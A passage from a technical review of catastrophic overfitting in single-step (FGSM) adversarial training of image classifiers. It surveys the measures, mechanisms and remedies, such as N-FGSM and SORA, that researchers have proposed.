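Gradient alignment is limited by its reliance on random points. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, a random point lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.0 from the original, compared with 1.74 for the FGSM point. A random step also moves the image very little along any particular direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few directions have high curvature, so alignment could stay high while the loss curves sharply along the path of the attack. PertAlign, a related measure by Teymourian and colleagues, instead uses the gradient at the attacked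 image, which can be obtained during training with almost no extra computation.

The linear approximation error measures the failure of the prediction itself. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, define it as

$$\left|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g\cdot\delta\,\right|,$$

where δ is the FGSM perturbation. FGSM training already computes all three terms, so tracking the error costs almost nothing. In the one-pixel example it equals ½hε². Li and Yu found that its average over the training set jumped at the moment of collapse.

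A large error doesn't always mean that the attack has failed, because taking the absolute value removes the sign that shows whether the loss bends up or down. A small error doesn't guarantee that the attack has succeeded, because the formula compares the loss only at the two ends of the step and can miss a peak in between. The error is also hard to compare across networks because it scales with the loss. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies the error by ten but doesn't change the worst perturbation.

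A third option is to run PGD too and take the cosine between its perturbation and FGSM's. If both attacks move every colour value by the full budget, a cosine of 0.5 means that they moved a quarter of the values in opposite directions. Running PGD-10 takes ten more gradients per image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the cosine was very highly correlated with gradient alignment throughout their experiments, so they based their remedy on alignment, which takes less compute.

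The cosine compares only directions, so it doesn't detect overshooting. In the example with h = 64, PGD with small steps would stop near 4/255 while FGSM would continue to 8/255, yet the cosine would be 1. Comparing the losses after the two attacks would reveal the difference. The cosine can also be low when FGSM is as effective as PGD, because an image may have several equally harmful perturbations.

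Both comparisons assume that PGD works. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, found an exception when they added an artificial pattern to each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Once FGSM training had collapsed, even PGD with 50 steps failed to find adversarial examples, but AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust. They attribute this to curvature high enough to obstruct PGD as well. On their other datasets, PGD and AutoAttack agreed.

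### Curvature in a piecewise linear network

Researchers usually measure curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. An eigenvalue gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along a particular direction, the corresponding eigenvector. For a CIFAR-10 image the Hessian has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, so computing all of it for many images would be slow. But the product of H with any direction w requires only two gradients:

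$$Hw\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+tw)-\nabla\ell(x-tw)}{2t}.$$

The Lanczos method finds the largest eigenvalues from such products. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it repeatedly by H, and builds a small matrix whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of H. Twenty multiplications would take forty gradients per image, so this method takes much more computation than gradient alignment. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used a step t of 0.1 and averaged the largest eigenvalue over 100 training images.

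The method can work for ReLU networks because its finite step t can cross the boundaries between linear pieces, where the gradient jumps. The difference between the two gradients then includes these jumps, which cause most of the bending that matters to an attacker. Within each piece, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, the Hessian of the class scores is exactly zero, so the loss bends there only because of the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

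The result therefore depends on the step size. If the slope along w changes from 1 to −1 at a boundary right next to the image, the formula gives a curvature of −1/t, which is −10 for a step of 0.1 and −100 for a step of 0.01. Curvature values from different studies are comparable only if the studies used similar steps. If w has length 1, a step of 0.1 covers only about a seventeenth of the distance to the FGSM point, so the estimate leaves out any boundaries further away.

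The largest eigenvalue measures the strongest upward bend in the loss, but overshooting comes from a downward bend. A loss that repeatedly rises and falls within the budget bends both ways, so an average over many images will probably still reflect the change. A given curvature also matters less where the loss is steep. The thresholds of 32 and 64 apply to a slope of 1, and for a slope of 100 they rise to about 3,200 and 6,400.

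### A nearly linear loss can still be easy to attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and then continued training it on adversarial examples for 20 epochs. This sharply reduced the curvature of its loss. They attacked both versions with a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.2% |
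| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 56.9% |

The ordinary network is linear enough for one step to fool it on most images, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, but too curved for that step to show how vulnerable it is. Fine-tuning made the network both more linear and more robust, and afterwards FGSM was almost as effective as PGD. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) similarly found that two kinds of robust training each reduced a normalised measure of curvature more than a thousandfold.

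A network with a nearly linear loss can still be vulnerable to attack. Logistic regression, for example, has a gradient alignment of 1, but FGSM can fool it almost every time. If a loss is linear with gradient g, the shortest perturbation that raises it by c has length c/‖g‖, so a steep linear loss offers little protection. A small gradient doesn't prove that a network is robust either, since gradient masking can produce one in a vulnerable network.

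Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives a related warning about a robustness certificate, a guarantee that no perturbation below some size can do more than a stated amount of harm. The certificate is based on an upper limit on curvature, calculated from a network's last layer. It leaves out the slope of the loss, on the grounds that training has reached a minimum. But a minimum only requires the average slope over the training set to be zero, and individual examples can still have steep slopes. In one case the certificate underestimated the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210. Opazo also shows that adding the same numbers to the last-layer weights of every class changes no prediction but can make the curvature limit arbitrarily large.

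*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared two small networks trained with 20-step PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One was trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Durgule recorded every step of a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 on 3,000 images that each network classified correctly. The average losses at the end of the attack were similar, at 0.388 for the first network and 0.440 for the second. But at a budget of 0.2, the first network's robust accuracy was only 8.35%, compared with 68.24% for the second.

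The contrast is less striking than it looks, because the loss curves and the accuracies come from different budgets. Durgule recorded the losses at 0.1, where the two networks were almost equally robust (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar losses are expected. The comparison does show that a smooth loss within a small budget is weak evidence of robustness at a larger one.

The result for gradients doesn't have this problem. Durgule measured the cosine between gradients at successive steps of the attack, which is close to gradient alignment but follows the path of PGD instead of sampling random points. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second. The second network was far less linear by this measure, yet slightly more robust at 0.1 and much more robust at 0.2. The study covers one dataset and one small architecture, so the size of the effect may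 not carry over to larger networks. But it does show that ranking networks by the linearity of their loss can place a more robust network below a less robust one.

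## How local linearity collapses during single-step training

Researchers saw parts of this collapse years before it had a name. In 2016 and 2017, two groups trained large ImageNet classifiers against single-step attacks, and both found that the attacks were suspiciously weak after training.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced half the images in every training batch with single-step adversarial examples. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, and attacking the images with a budget of 8/255 raised its accuracy to 88.7%.

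Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. In a two-class problem with a nearly linear classifier, FGSM adds roughly the same pattern to every image of one class and the negative of that pattern to every image of the other. A network that detects the pattern can get the label from it and ignore the rest of the image. Kurakin and colleagues believed something like this had happened, because the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label. It also vanished when the attack took many steps, which presumably makes perturbations less predictable. When they re-examined the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to notice among the errors the attack caused.

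The main experiments instead used an attack that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely. Accuracy on attacked images then stayed a few points below clean accuracy, as it should. But a many-step version of the same attack, with a budget of 16/255, still cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of an ordinary network.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never uses the correct label, which the original explanation doesn't predict. It instead proposes a geometric explanation, that moving an image in the attack direction can lower the loss in these networks, which is the overshooting described in the previous section. If the loss were linear, FGSM would raise it on every image. For FGSM to correct a wrong answer, the loss generally has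 to rise at first and then fall within the budget. Label leaking therefore implies that local linearity has partly broken down, whether or not the network is detecting a pattern.

### A degenerate way to make the training loss small

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, looked at the training objective itself. Single-step training replaces the worst perturbation with the one that FGSM returns:

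$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \ell\big(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y;\, \theta\big)$$

The weights θ appear twice here, because they determine both the loss and the attack. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore make this quantity small in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that even the worst perturbation within the budget causes little loss. Or its loss can be so far from linear that FGSM picks a bad perturbation:

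$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

They then tested the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack, with a budget of 16/256:

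| Measurement | Ordinary network | After single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the single-step attack, as a share of the loss under a many-step attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between single-step and many-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under the single-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under the single-step attack after a random first step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

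The longer gradient rules out the simplest explanation, that the loss had become flat around the images. In the last row, the modified attack uses half its budget on a random move and the other half on one gradient step from there. It computes no more gradients than the unmodified attack, but raises the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random move raise it only to 58.3%, so a random first move works better than following the gradient at the original image.

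An adversarially trained network could resist its training attack because the network is robust or because the attack has become weaker, so Tramèr and colleagues also tested the perturbations on other networks. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network caused a 39.2% error rate in a third, undefended network, while those computed on the adversarially trained network caused only 31.1%, so the perturbations themselves had become weaker. Perturbations from the undefended network also did more damage to the trained network (36.3% error) than perturbations computed from its own gradients.

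These measurements were made on a finished network, so we can't tell from them when or how the change happened. The network was also never very close to linear, since even the ordinary version had a cosine of only 0.13. Standard code doesn't directly train the network to make FGSM fail, because it computes the perturbation first and then treats it as a constant when it updates the weights. If gradient descent reaches a degenerate minimum, it must do so as a side effect of fitting the perturbed images.

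### The collapse measured epoch by epoch

During the run described earlier, in which an 18-layer ResNet collapsed around epoch 23, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also recorded the average loss under each attack and the gradient alignment, all on test images.

Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so one step was almost as damaging as many. Then, within a single epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. This means the typical angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby grew from about 18 degrees to about 87, nearly perpendicular. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time.

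Alignment in this network was 0.85 before training, with random weights. It was higher than that just before the collapse, so the collapse doesn't look like a slow decline that finally crossed a threshold. Alignment does decline gradually, without a sharp drop, in PGD training on CIFAR-10 and in FGSM training on ImageNet with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Networks can apparently lose some local linearity and still be trained robustly.

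### A collapse caused by one filter

An 18-layer network has too many parts to see which of them makes the loss nonlinear, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the smallest network that still collapses. Theirs had a single convolutional layer of four 3-by-3-pixel filters, followed by ReLU units and an output layer. Trained with a budget of 10/255, it collapsed around epoch 6 in the same pattern as the ResNet. The PGD loss grew about tenfold while the FGSM loss fell.

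After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours. A simple version multiplies the centre pixel by 4 and subtracts the pixels above, below, left and right, so its output is zero on a uniform patch of any brightness. Adding random noise of up to 10/255 to every pixel typically moves the output by about 0.10, all of which is noise. A filter that averages nine pixels outputs 0.5 on a mid-grey patch, and the same noise typically moves that output by less than 0.01.

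The ReLU units turn this sensitivity into a change of gradient. On a clean image, the output of the Laplace filter, after adding its bias, was slightly negative at most positions. The ReLU units there were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added noise, nearly half of the units switched on. For a network with one filter, they give the gradient alignment as

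$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\, s_i\, t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\, s_i\;\sum_i u_i^2\, t_i}},$$

where uᵢ is the output weight at position i, sᵢ is 1 if the unit there is on for the clean image and 0 if it is off, and tᵢ is the same for the noisy image. Suppose there are 1,000 positions with equal output weights. If 10 units are on before the noise and 500 afterwards, including the original 10, the alignment is 10/√(10 × 500), or 0.14. With an ordinary filter, 500 units might be on before and 500 after, with 490 in common. The alignment is then 0.98.

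FGSM computes its perturbation from the gradient at the clean image, where almost all of these units are off, so the linear prediction leaves them out. The perturbation then switches many of them on, which makes the actual output differ from the prediction.

Setting the Laplace filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In this network, then, one filter was responsible for most of the lost linearity. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than two curves moving together. The experiment doesn't explain why training produced such a filter. From the collapse to the end of training, the filter kept its direction while its weights and the output weights attached to it grew far larger than those of the other three filters, so training evidently kept reinforcing it. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could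 not find particular filters responsible for the loss of linearity.

### Why alignment is high at the start

The same small network helps explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that with random Gaussian weights, zero biases and very many filters and image patches, gradient alignment is at least

$$\max\left\{\,1-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(\hat w\cdot z)^2/\varepsilon^2}\right]^{1/2},\; 0.5\right\},$$

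where z is a patch of pixels with random values between 0 and 1 and ŵ is a random filter scaled to length 1.

The proof first shows that contributions from different filters cancel on average, which leaves essentially the chance that a unit that is on for the clean patch stays on after the noise is added. The noise is as likely to raise the unit's input as to lower it, so this chance can't fall below one half, however large the budget, which accounts for the 0.5. If the unit's input is usually much larger than the noise, the unit almost always stays on and alignment is close to 1.

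At realistic budgets, a unit's input is much larger than the change noise makes to it. A 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values, which gives ŵ·z a typical size of about 0.58. Noise of up to 10/255 per value changes it by about 0.023, a twenty-fifth as much, and only about one active unit in 80 switches off. The Laplace filter is an exception because its weights sum to zero, which random weights very rarely come close to doing. On a smooth patch its input is close to zero, and the noise determines whether the unit is on.

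The lemma covers one layer and idealised patches, but it is consistent with the ResNet's initial alignment of 0.85. It is also consistent with the earlier theorems showing that a random network's gradient barely changes over the distance an attack has to travel. Training can therefore begin with an attack that works, but the lemma does not restrict the weights that training reaches later.

### Misclassified points between the image and the attack

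Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined the straight path from an image to its single-step adversarial example. A collapsed network often classifies both ends of this path correctly but misclassifies a stretch in the middle, which they call decision boundary distortion. They measure it on images that the network classifies correctly both before the attack and after the full step. The distortion is the share of these images that the network misclassifies at some shorter step in the same direction, kε with k between 0 and 1. They tested 100 points along each path.

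A CIFAR-10 network was trained for 200 epochs using FGSM from a random start, with a budget of 8/255. At epoch 22, distortion appeared and accuracy under seven-step PGD on the training images fell sharply. From epoch 45 to epoch 72, the distortion went away and robust accuracy came back. Then the distortion returned, robust accuracy fell again, and the network never recovered. Networks trained with two-step PGD or seven-step TRADES never showed distortion.

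In the epoch of the final collapse, PGD accuracy began to fall after batch 240. The average size of the PGD perturbations also fell, because PGD was now finding errors closer to the original image. The squared length of the gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. Kim and colleagues also plotted the loss around a single photograph of a dog. Before the network trained on the attacked version, it classified the region around the photo correctly. Afterwards, it misclassified a band of images between the original and the attacked version. This is only one image, but it is consistent with the idea that fitting the attacked version can cause errors at smaller perturbations along the same path.

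*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports the same reversal. Small perturbations do less harm than large ones in a robust network, but they can do more harm than large ones after the collapse. The collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues attacked also showed this reversal.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the fixed size of the step, not its direction. For each image, their modified training method tries two to four points along the path and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies, or on the full step if it misclassifies none. This prevented the collapse. With three points, the network kept 33.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0.1% for the standard version. To test whether smaller perturbations alone explained this, they trained another network whose budget in each epoch equalled the average perturbation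 their method had used. It still collapsed, so the size apparently has to suit each image.

This is good evidence that the unchecked middle of the FGSM path contributes to the collapse, but weaker evidence that direction doesn't matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM and PGD perturbations point in nearly unrelated directions after a collapse, so the direction deteriorates too. Both findings can hold if a collapsed network has harmful points in many directions, including some a short way along the FGSM path.

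### Images on which the attack backfires

Distortion describes the label along the path. Lin and colleagues looked at the loss at its two ends. They call an adversarial example abnormal if the attack step lowers the loss:

$$\ell(x+\eta+\delta) \;<\; \ell(x+\eta),$$

where η is the random start and δ the gradient step. As noted earlier, their network contained a few abnormal examples before it collapsed in epoch 9, and their number then rose steeply. They also plotted the loss around individual images one epoch before the collapse. It was visibly more curved around the abnormal examples than around normal ones. By this account the network was slightly distorted while its robust accuracy was still good.

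Once the collapse began, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in only 18 weight updates. Over the same updates, the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. Lin and colleagues also measured how far the attack step moved the network's output scores. Before the collapse, the movement was similar for normal and abnormal examples. In epoch 9 it grew to 13 times its earlier size for the abnormal examples, and the increase for the normal examples came one epoch later. Lin and colleagues take this delay as evidence that the distortion starts at the abnormal examples and spreads from there, although a common cause that affects the more fragile images first would produce the same delay.

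Some training images seem more likely than others to lead to collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divides the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by the length of their gradients and trains a separate network on each group. As the attack step gets larger, the networks trained on images with long gradients collapse first.

### The feedback loop

These observations suggest a loop, which Lin and colleagues call a vicious circle. The loss becomes nonlinear near a few images, and on those images the attack overshoots and returns a harmless perturbation. Training on that perturbation does nothing to correct the network's errors nearer the original image and may add to them. The loss then becomes nonlinear near more images, and the attack fails on those as well.

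Researchers have directly measured the abnormal examples before the collapse, the rapid growth in their number and the failure of the attack afterwards. The claim that training on abnormal examples makes the loss more curved is an inference with some experimental support. When Lin and colleagues left these examples out of training, the collapse came later but still happened. Abnormal examples therefore speed up the distortion, but something else can produce it without them. Lin and colleagues point out that removing an example does not smooth the loss around it, which would explain why the collapse was only delayed.

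Training doesn't repair the damage because the training loss depends on only one point per image, the end of the attack step. While the attack works, that point has a high loss, and lowering it makes the network more robust. Once the attack fails, the harmful perturbations lie elsewhere, and the training loss contains no term for them. The loss could rise and fall steeply between the original image and the end of the step without affecting the objective. This follows from the form of the objective rather than from an experiment, although *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by tracking the weights batch by batch.

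Accuracy figures suggest that training after the collapse differs slightly from ordinary training on clean images, although researchers often describe it that way. Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks classified 84.5% of clean test images correctly, well below the 94.03% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained with ordinary training, even though more than 120 epochs remained after the final collapse. But the same networks classified 95.1% of test images correctly when an FGSM perturbation was added. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images that the networks already classified correctly, overall accuracy was 84.4%, almost the same as on clean images. Nearly all of the extra 10.7 points must therefore come from images that the networks misclassified until FGSM changed them, which is a more extreme form of the label leaking already seen on a different dataset.

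The loop can also reverse, so that a collapsed network becomes robust again. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) tested networks every ten batches instead of once per epoch. Even a run that looked stable, trained with FGSM from random starts, had a sudden drop in robust accuracy and recovered within a few batches. In another experiment, they trained with plain FGSM, which would normally collapse permanently, but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped. The network collapsed several times and recovered each time. A network that had never been robust would need far longer to reach that accuracy, so the collapsed weights are probably still close to robust ones, and recovery requires an attack that finds the network's errors. The temporary recovery in Kim and colleagues' run, between epochs 45 and 72,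 also fits this explanation.

There is fairly strong evidence that a failing attack keeps the loss curved and that a working attack straightens it again. What starts the process is less clear. At the scale of epochs, alignment, distortion and robust accuracy all change together, so their timing doesn't show which causes which. Finer measurements suggest that alignment falls first. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. But the fall in alignment did not necessarily cause the drop in accuracy, since another change in the network could have produced both.

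Interventions give better evidence than timing about what causes catastrophic overfitting. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty for keeping gradients aligned, prevents it, which suggests that losing local linearity is a necessary step. This result doesn't explain why a network with a gradient alignment of 0.95 should begin to lose local linearity. The loop requires a few images around which the loss is already curved, and neither the loop nor the initialisation lemma explains why those images exist.

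## Random starts, noise and step sizes as remedies

Many remedies for catastrophic overfitting change only how training computes its perturbations, so they also test explanations of its cause. Varying the perturbations should prevent the collapse if it happens because they are too similar, while shrinking them should prevent it if it happens because they are too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

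### Starting from a random point

FGSM from a random start, or FGSM-RS, draws a starting point η uniformly from the whole budget, takes one gradient step of size α from there, and sets any value that has moved more than ε back to the limit:

$$\delta=\text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla\ell(x+\eta))\big).$$

Wong and colleagues obtained 44.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a step of 8/255 and 46.06% with a step of 10/255. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, which is mostly unrelated to the current images, gave 42.37%. They concluded that starting away from the original image mattered more than the choice of starting point.

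They think a random start helps by varying the size of the changes, since plain FGSM trains the network only on full-sized ones. The random-start attack of Tramèr and colleagues is similarly limited, because its two half-sized steps leave every pixel value either unchanged or changed by the full budget. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, training with this attack gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Switching to a uniform random start raised the average to 72.92%, and also using a full-sized step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point.

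Another run is also consistent with this explanation. Its step size was 16/255, twice the perturbation limit, so every value reached or passed the limit wherever it started and was clipped back to it. Robust accuracy fell to zero despite the random starts. But the perturbations were also as long as those of plain FGSM, so either their length or their lack of variety could have caused the failure.

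### Variety or length

To test whether training needs varied perturbations, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD-10 but pushed every colour value of the finished perturbation to +ε or −ε. The network was therefore trained only on corners of the budget, as in FGSM training. Over five runs it reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Perturbations from the interior of the budget are therefore unnecessary, at least when the corner is found with ten gradient steps. The experiment does not show whether they help when training uses a one-step attack, which may land on a poor corner.

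They proposed instead that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. For an image with d colour values and a step of at most 2ε, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}} .$$

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, a value whose gradient is positive reaches the limit of ε if its random start is above −0.25ε, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise, its final position is uniformly distributed between 0.25ε and ε. The average squared change is 0.79ε², so the perturbation is about 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, its Euclidean length is 1.54 instead of 1.74. Since the error of the linear approximation grows with the squared length, the upper bound on that error falls by about a fifth. At a step of 2ε, the same calculation gives the full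 FGSM length, which agrees with the collapse at 16/255.

If perturbation length is what matters, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should do as well as FGSM-RS. Multiplying the full step of 8/255 by 0.89 gives about 7/255. With early stopping, FGSM with this smaller step and no randomness reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. Randomness is evidently not needed for good results at this budget.

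Shortening the perturbation does not prevent catastrophic overfitting, but only delays it to larger budgets. FGSM-RS raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 its robust accuracy was zero. The random start probably does something besides shortening the perturbation, because an FGSM-RS perturbation at 9/255 is about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation at 8/255, where plain FGSM collapses.

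### Longer perturbations that don't cause a collapse

Stronger evidence against the length explanation comes from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the image rather than as part of the attack:

1. Add uniform noise between −k and k to every colour value. The default k is 2ε, twice the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image.
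3. Move every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Train on the result without clipping it to the budget around the original image.

A colour value can therefore move by up to 3ε. The method takes as much compute as plain FGSM. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer ResNet under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, with the same perturbation budget in training and testing.

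| Budget | FGSM | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 56.62% | 58.85% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.08% | 48.12% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.56% | 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 36.43% | 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 27.67% | 32.22% |

Results under AutoAttack showed the same pattern, with N-FGSM reaching 44.36% robust accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255. On a training schedule like the one Rice and colleagues used, N-FGSM showed robust overfitting but not catastrophic overfitting.

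The expected squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation is d(k²/3 + α²), which is 7/3 of the squared length of a plain FGSM perturbation at the default settings. At 8/255, the N-FGSM perturbation is about 2.66 long, compared with 1.74 for plain FGSM. Even if only the gradient step counts, because the linear approximation starts from the noisy image, that step is exactly as long as in plain FGSM, which collapses.

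De Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise and the step separately at a budget of 8/255. With a step of 1.25ε, training collapsed at a noise level k of 0.5ε but reached 49.68% at k = ε. Perturbations in the successful run were longer, at about 1.38 times the full FGSM length, compared with 1.28 in the collapsed run. Raising the step to 1.5ε with k still at ε made training collapse. So a gradient step can be too long for a given amount of noise, and more noise allows a longer step. These results are consistent with that part of the length explanation, but total length doesn't predict which runs collapse.

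Neither the noise nor the gradient step works alone. FGSM with larger steps and no noise still collapsed, and training on noise without a gradient step gave little protection at larger budgets. Clipping the perturbation to ±ε also hurt, and hurt more as the noise grew. Clipping can cancel the effect of the gradient step. For example, if the noise raises a colour value by 2ε and the gradient step lowers it by ε, the total change is +ε, the same as clipping the noise alone would give.

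*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) arrived at almost the same method by simplifying GradAlign, the penalty on misaligned gradients, until only its noise was left. At 16/255 this gave 29.40% robust accuracy. Cutout, Mixup and CutMix, three common ways of varying training images by masking or blending them, all gave 0.00%, so varying the images is not enough. Niu and colleagues attribute the benefit to better local linearity. De Jorge and colleagues likewise found that the loss around a test image was nearly linear at the end of N-FGSM training, but badly distorted after FGSM or FGSM-RS had collapsed.

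Noise keeps the loss locally linear, plausibly because it moves the one point per image that FGSM training checks to a different place in every epoch. A narrow dip in the loss then no longer does much to lower the training loss. This explanation is close to Wong and colleagues' idea of variety and is compatible with the corner experiment. PGD searches for harmful perturbations at every step, so it relies less on random variation to find them.

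The amount of noise still needs tuning. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM needed k = 3ε at a budget of 12/255. A wider network needed k = 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. On SVHN at the two largest budgets, the wider network did better with a smaller step than with more noise. The budget at which plain FGSM collapses also depends on the architecture. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, it still worked at 8/255 and collapsed at 10/255.

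### Overfitting to one attack size

A collapsed network often fails on perturbations smaller than those it trained on, which suggests varying the size of the attack. Kim and colleagues did this by checking a few points along the attack path. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests, Kim's method kept 33.01% robust accuracy at 8/255 but only 1.88% at 16/255. Multiplying each FGSM-RS perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1 did better than Kim's method at every budget and never collapsed. But the random factor also shortens the perturbations, which weakens the attack. On the wider network at 8/255, random scaling gave 39.37% robust accuracy, about ten points less than N-FGSM.

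Teymourian and colleagues call the underlying problem epsilon overfitting: the network's accuracy rises and falls as the attack grows. The collapsed network described earlier was accurate at 6/255 but not at 2/255, and this pattern reversed when they moved the image against the gradient. They argue that a large, fixed step lets the network lower its loss only in the narrow region where the attack lands.

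To detect the problem early, they compare the gradient at the start of the attack step with the gradient at its end. PertAlign is the cosine between the two:

$$\text{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x'),\,\nabla\ell(x'+\alpha v)\big),$$

where x′ is the image after a random start and v is the attack direction, usually the signs of the gradient. Training computes the first gradient for the attack. The second needs only a slight extension of the backward pass that updates the weights.

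For a small step, they prove that

$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where the subscript marks the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient g. The step changes the gradient from g to about g + αHv. Only the perpendicular part turns it, by an angle of roughly α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖, and the cosine of a small angle is about one minus half its square. PertAlign therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient and ignores curvature that only makes it longer or shorter.

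For larger steps, PertAlign can also detect overshooting, which the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations did not detect. In the earlier example with one colour value and a slope of 1, the slope at the end of the step is 1 − hε. PertAlign is 1 while the bend h stays below about 32 and jumps to −1 above it, which is where FGSM begins to step over the peak.

In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. Gradient alignment gave the same warning but requires computing an extra gradient. The share of abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss falls during the attack, changed later.

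### Choosing the step from the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues' training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the attack step. If the loss is quadratic along the attack direction, the best step depends on pᵀHp, where p contains the signs of g. The gradient at the attacked image, g′, is then g + αHp, which gives pᵀHp without computing the Hessian. Substituting this into the formula for the peak gives

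$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The ratio r is the share of the original slope that remains at the end of the step. If r is 1, the slope hasn't changed and the best step is the largest one allowed. If r is 0, the step has landed on the peak, and if r is negative, it has gone past the peak.

For stability, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 2ε. It also averages r over recent batches and applies the new step to the next batch, so it needs no second attack. At a budget of 8/255, the step reaches its cap of 16/255 when r is above about 0.68, and falls to 5.1/255 when r is 0 and about 2.6/255 when r is −1. SORA starts from a random point and draws a separate step for each colour value, anywhere between zero and α*. It doesn't clip the total change to the budget.

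On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at its cap for almost all of training, so adapting it had little effect. If the noise and the gradient's signs are unrelated, perturbations at the cap average about 1.29 times the full FGSM length. SORA therefore avoids catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 as N-FGSM does, with long but varied perturbations.

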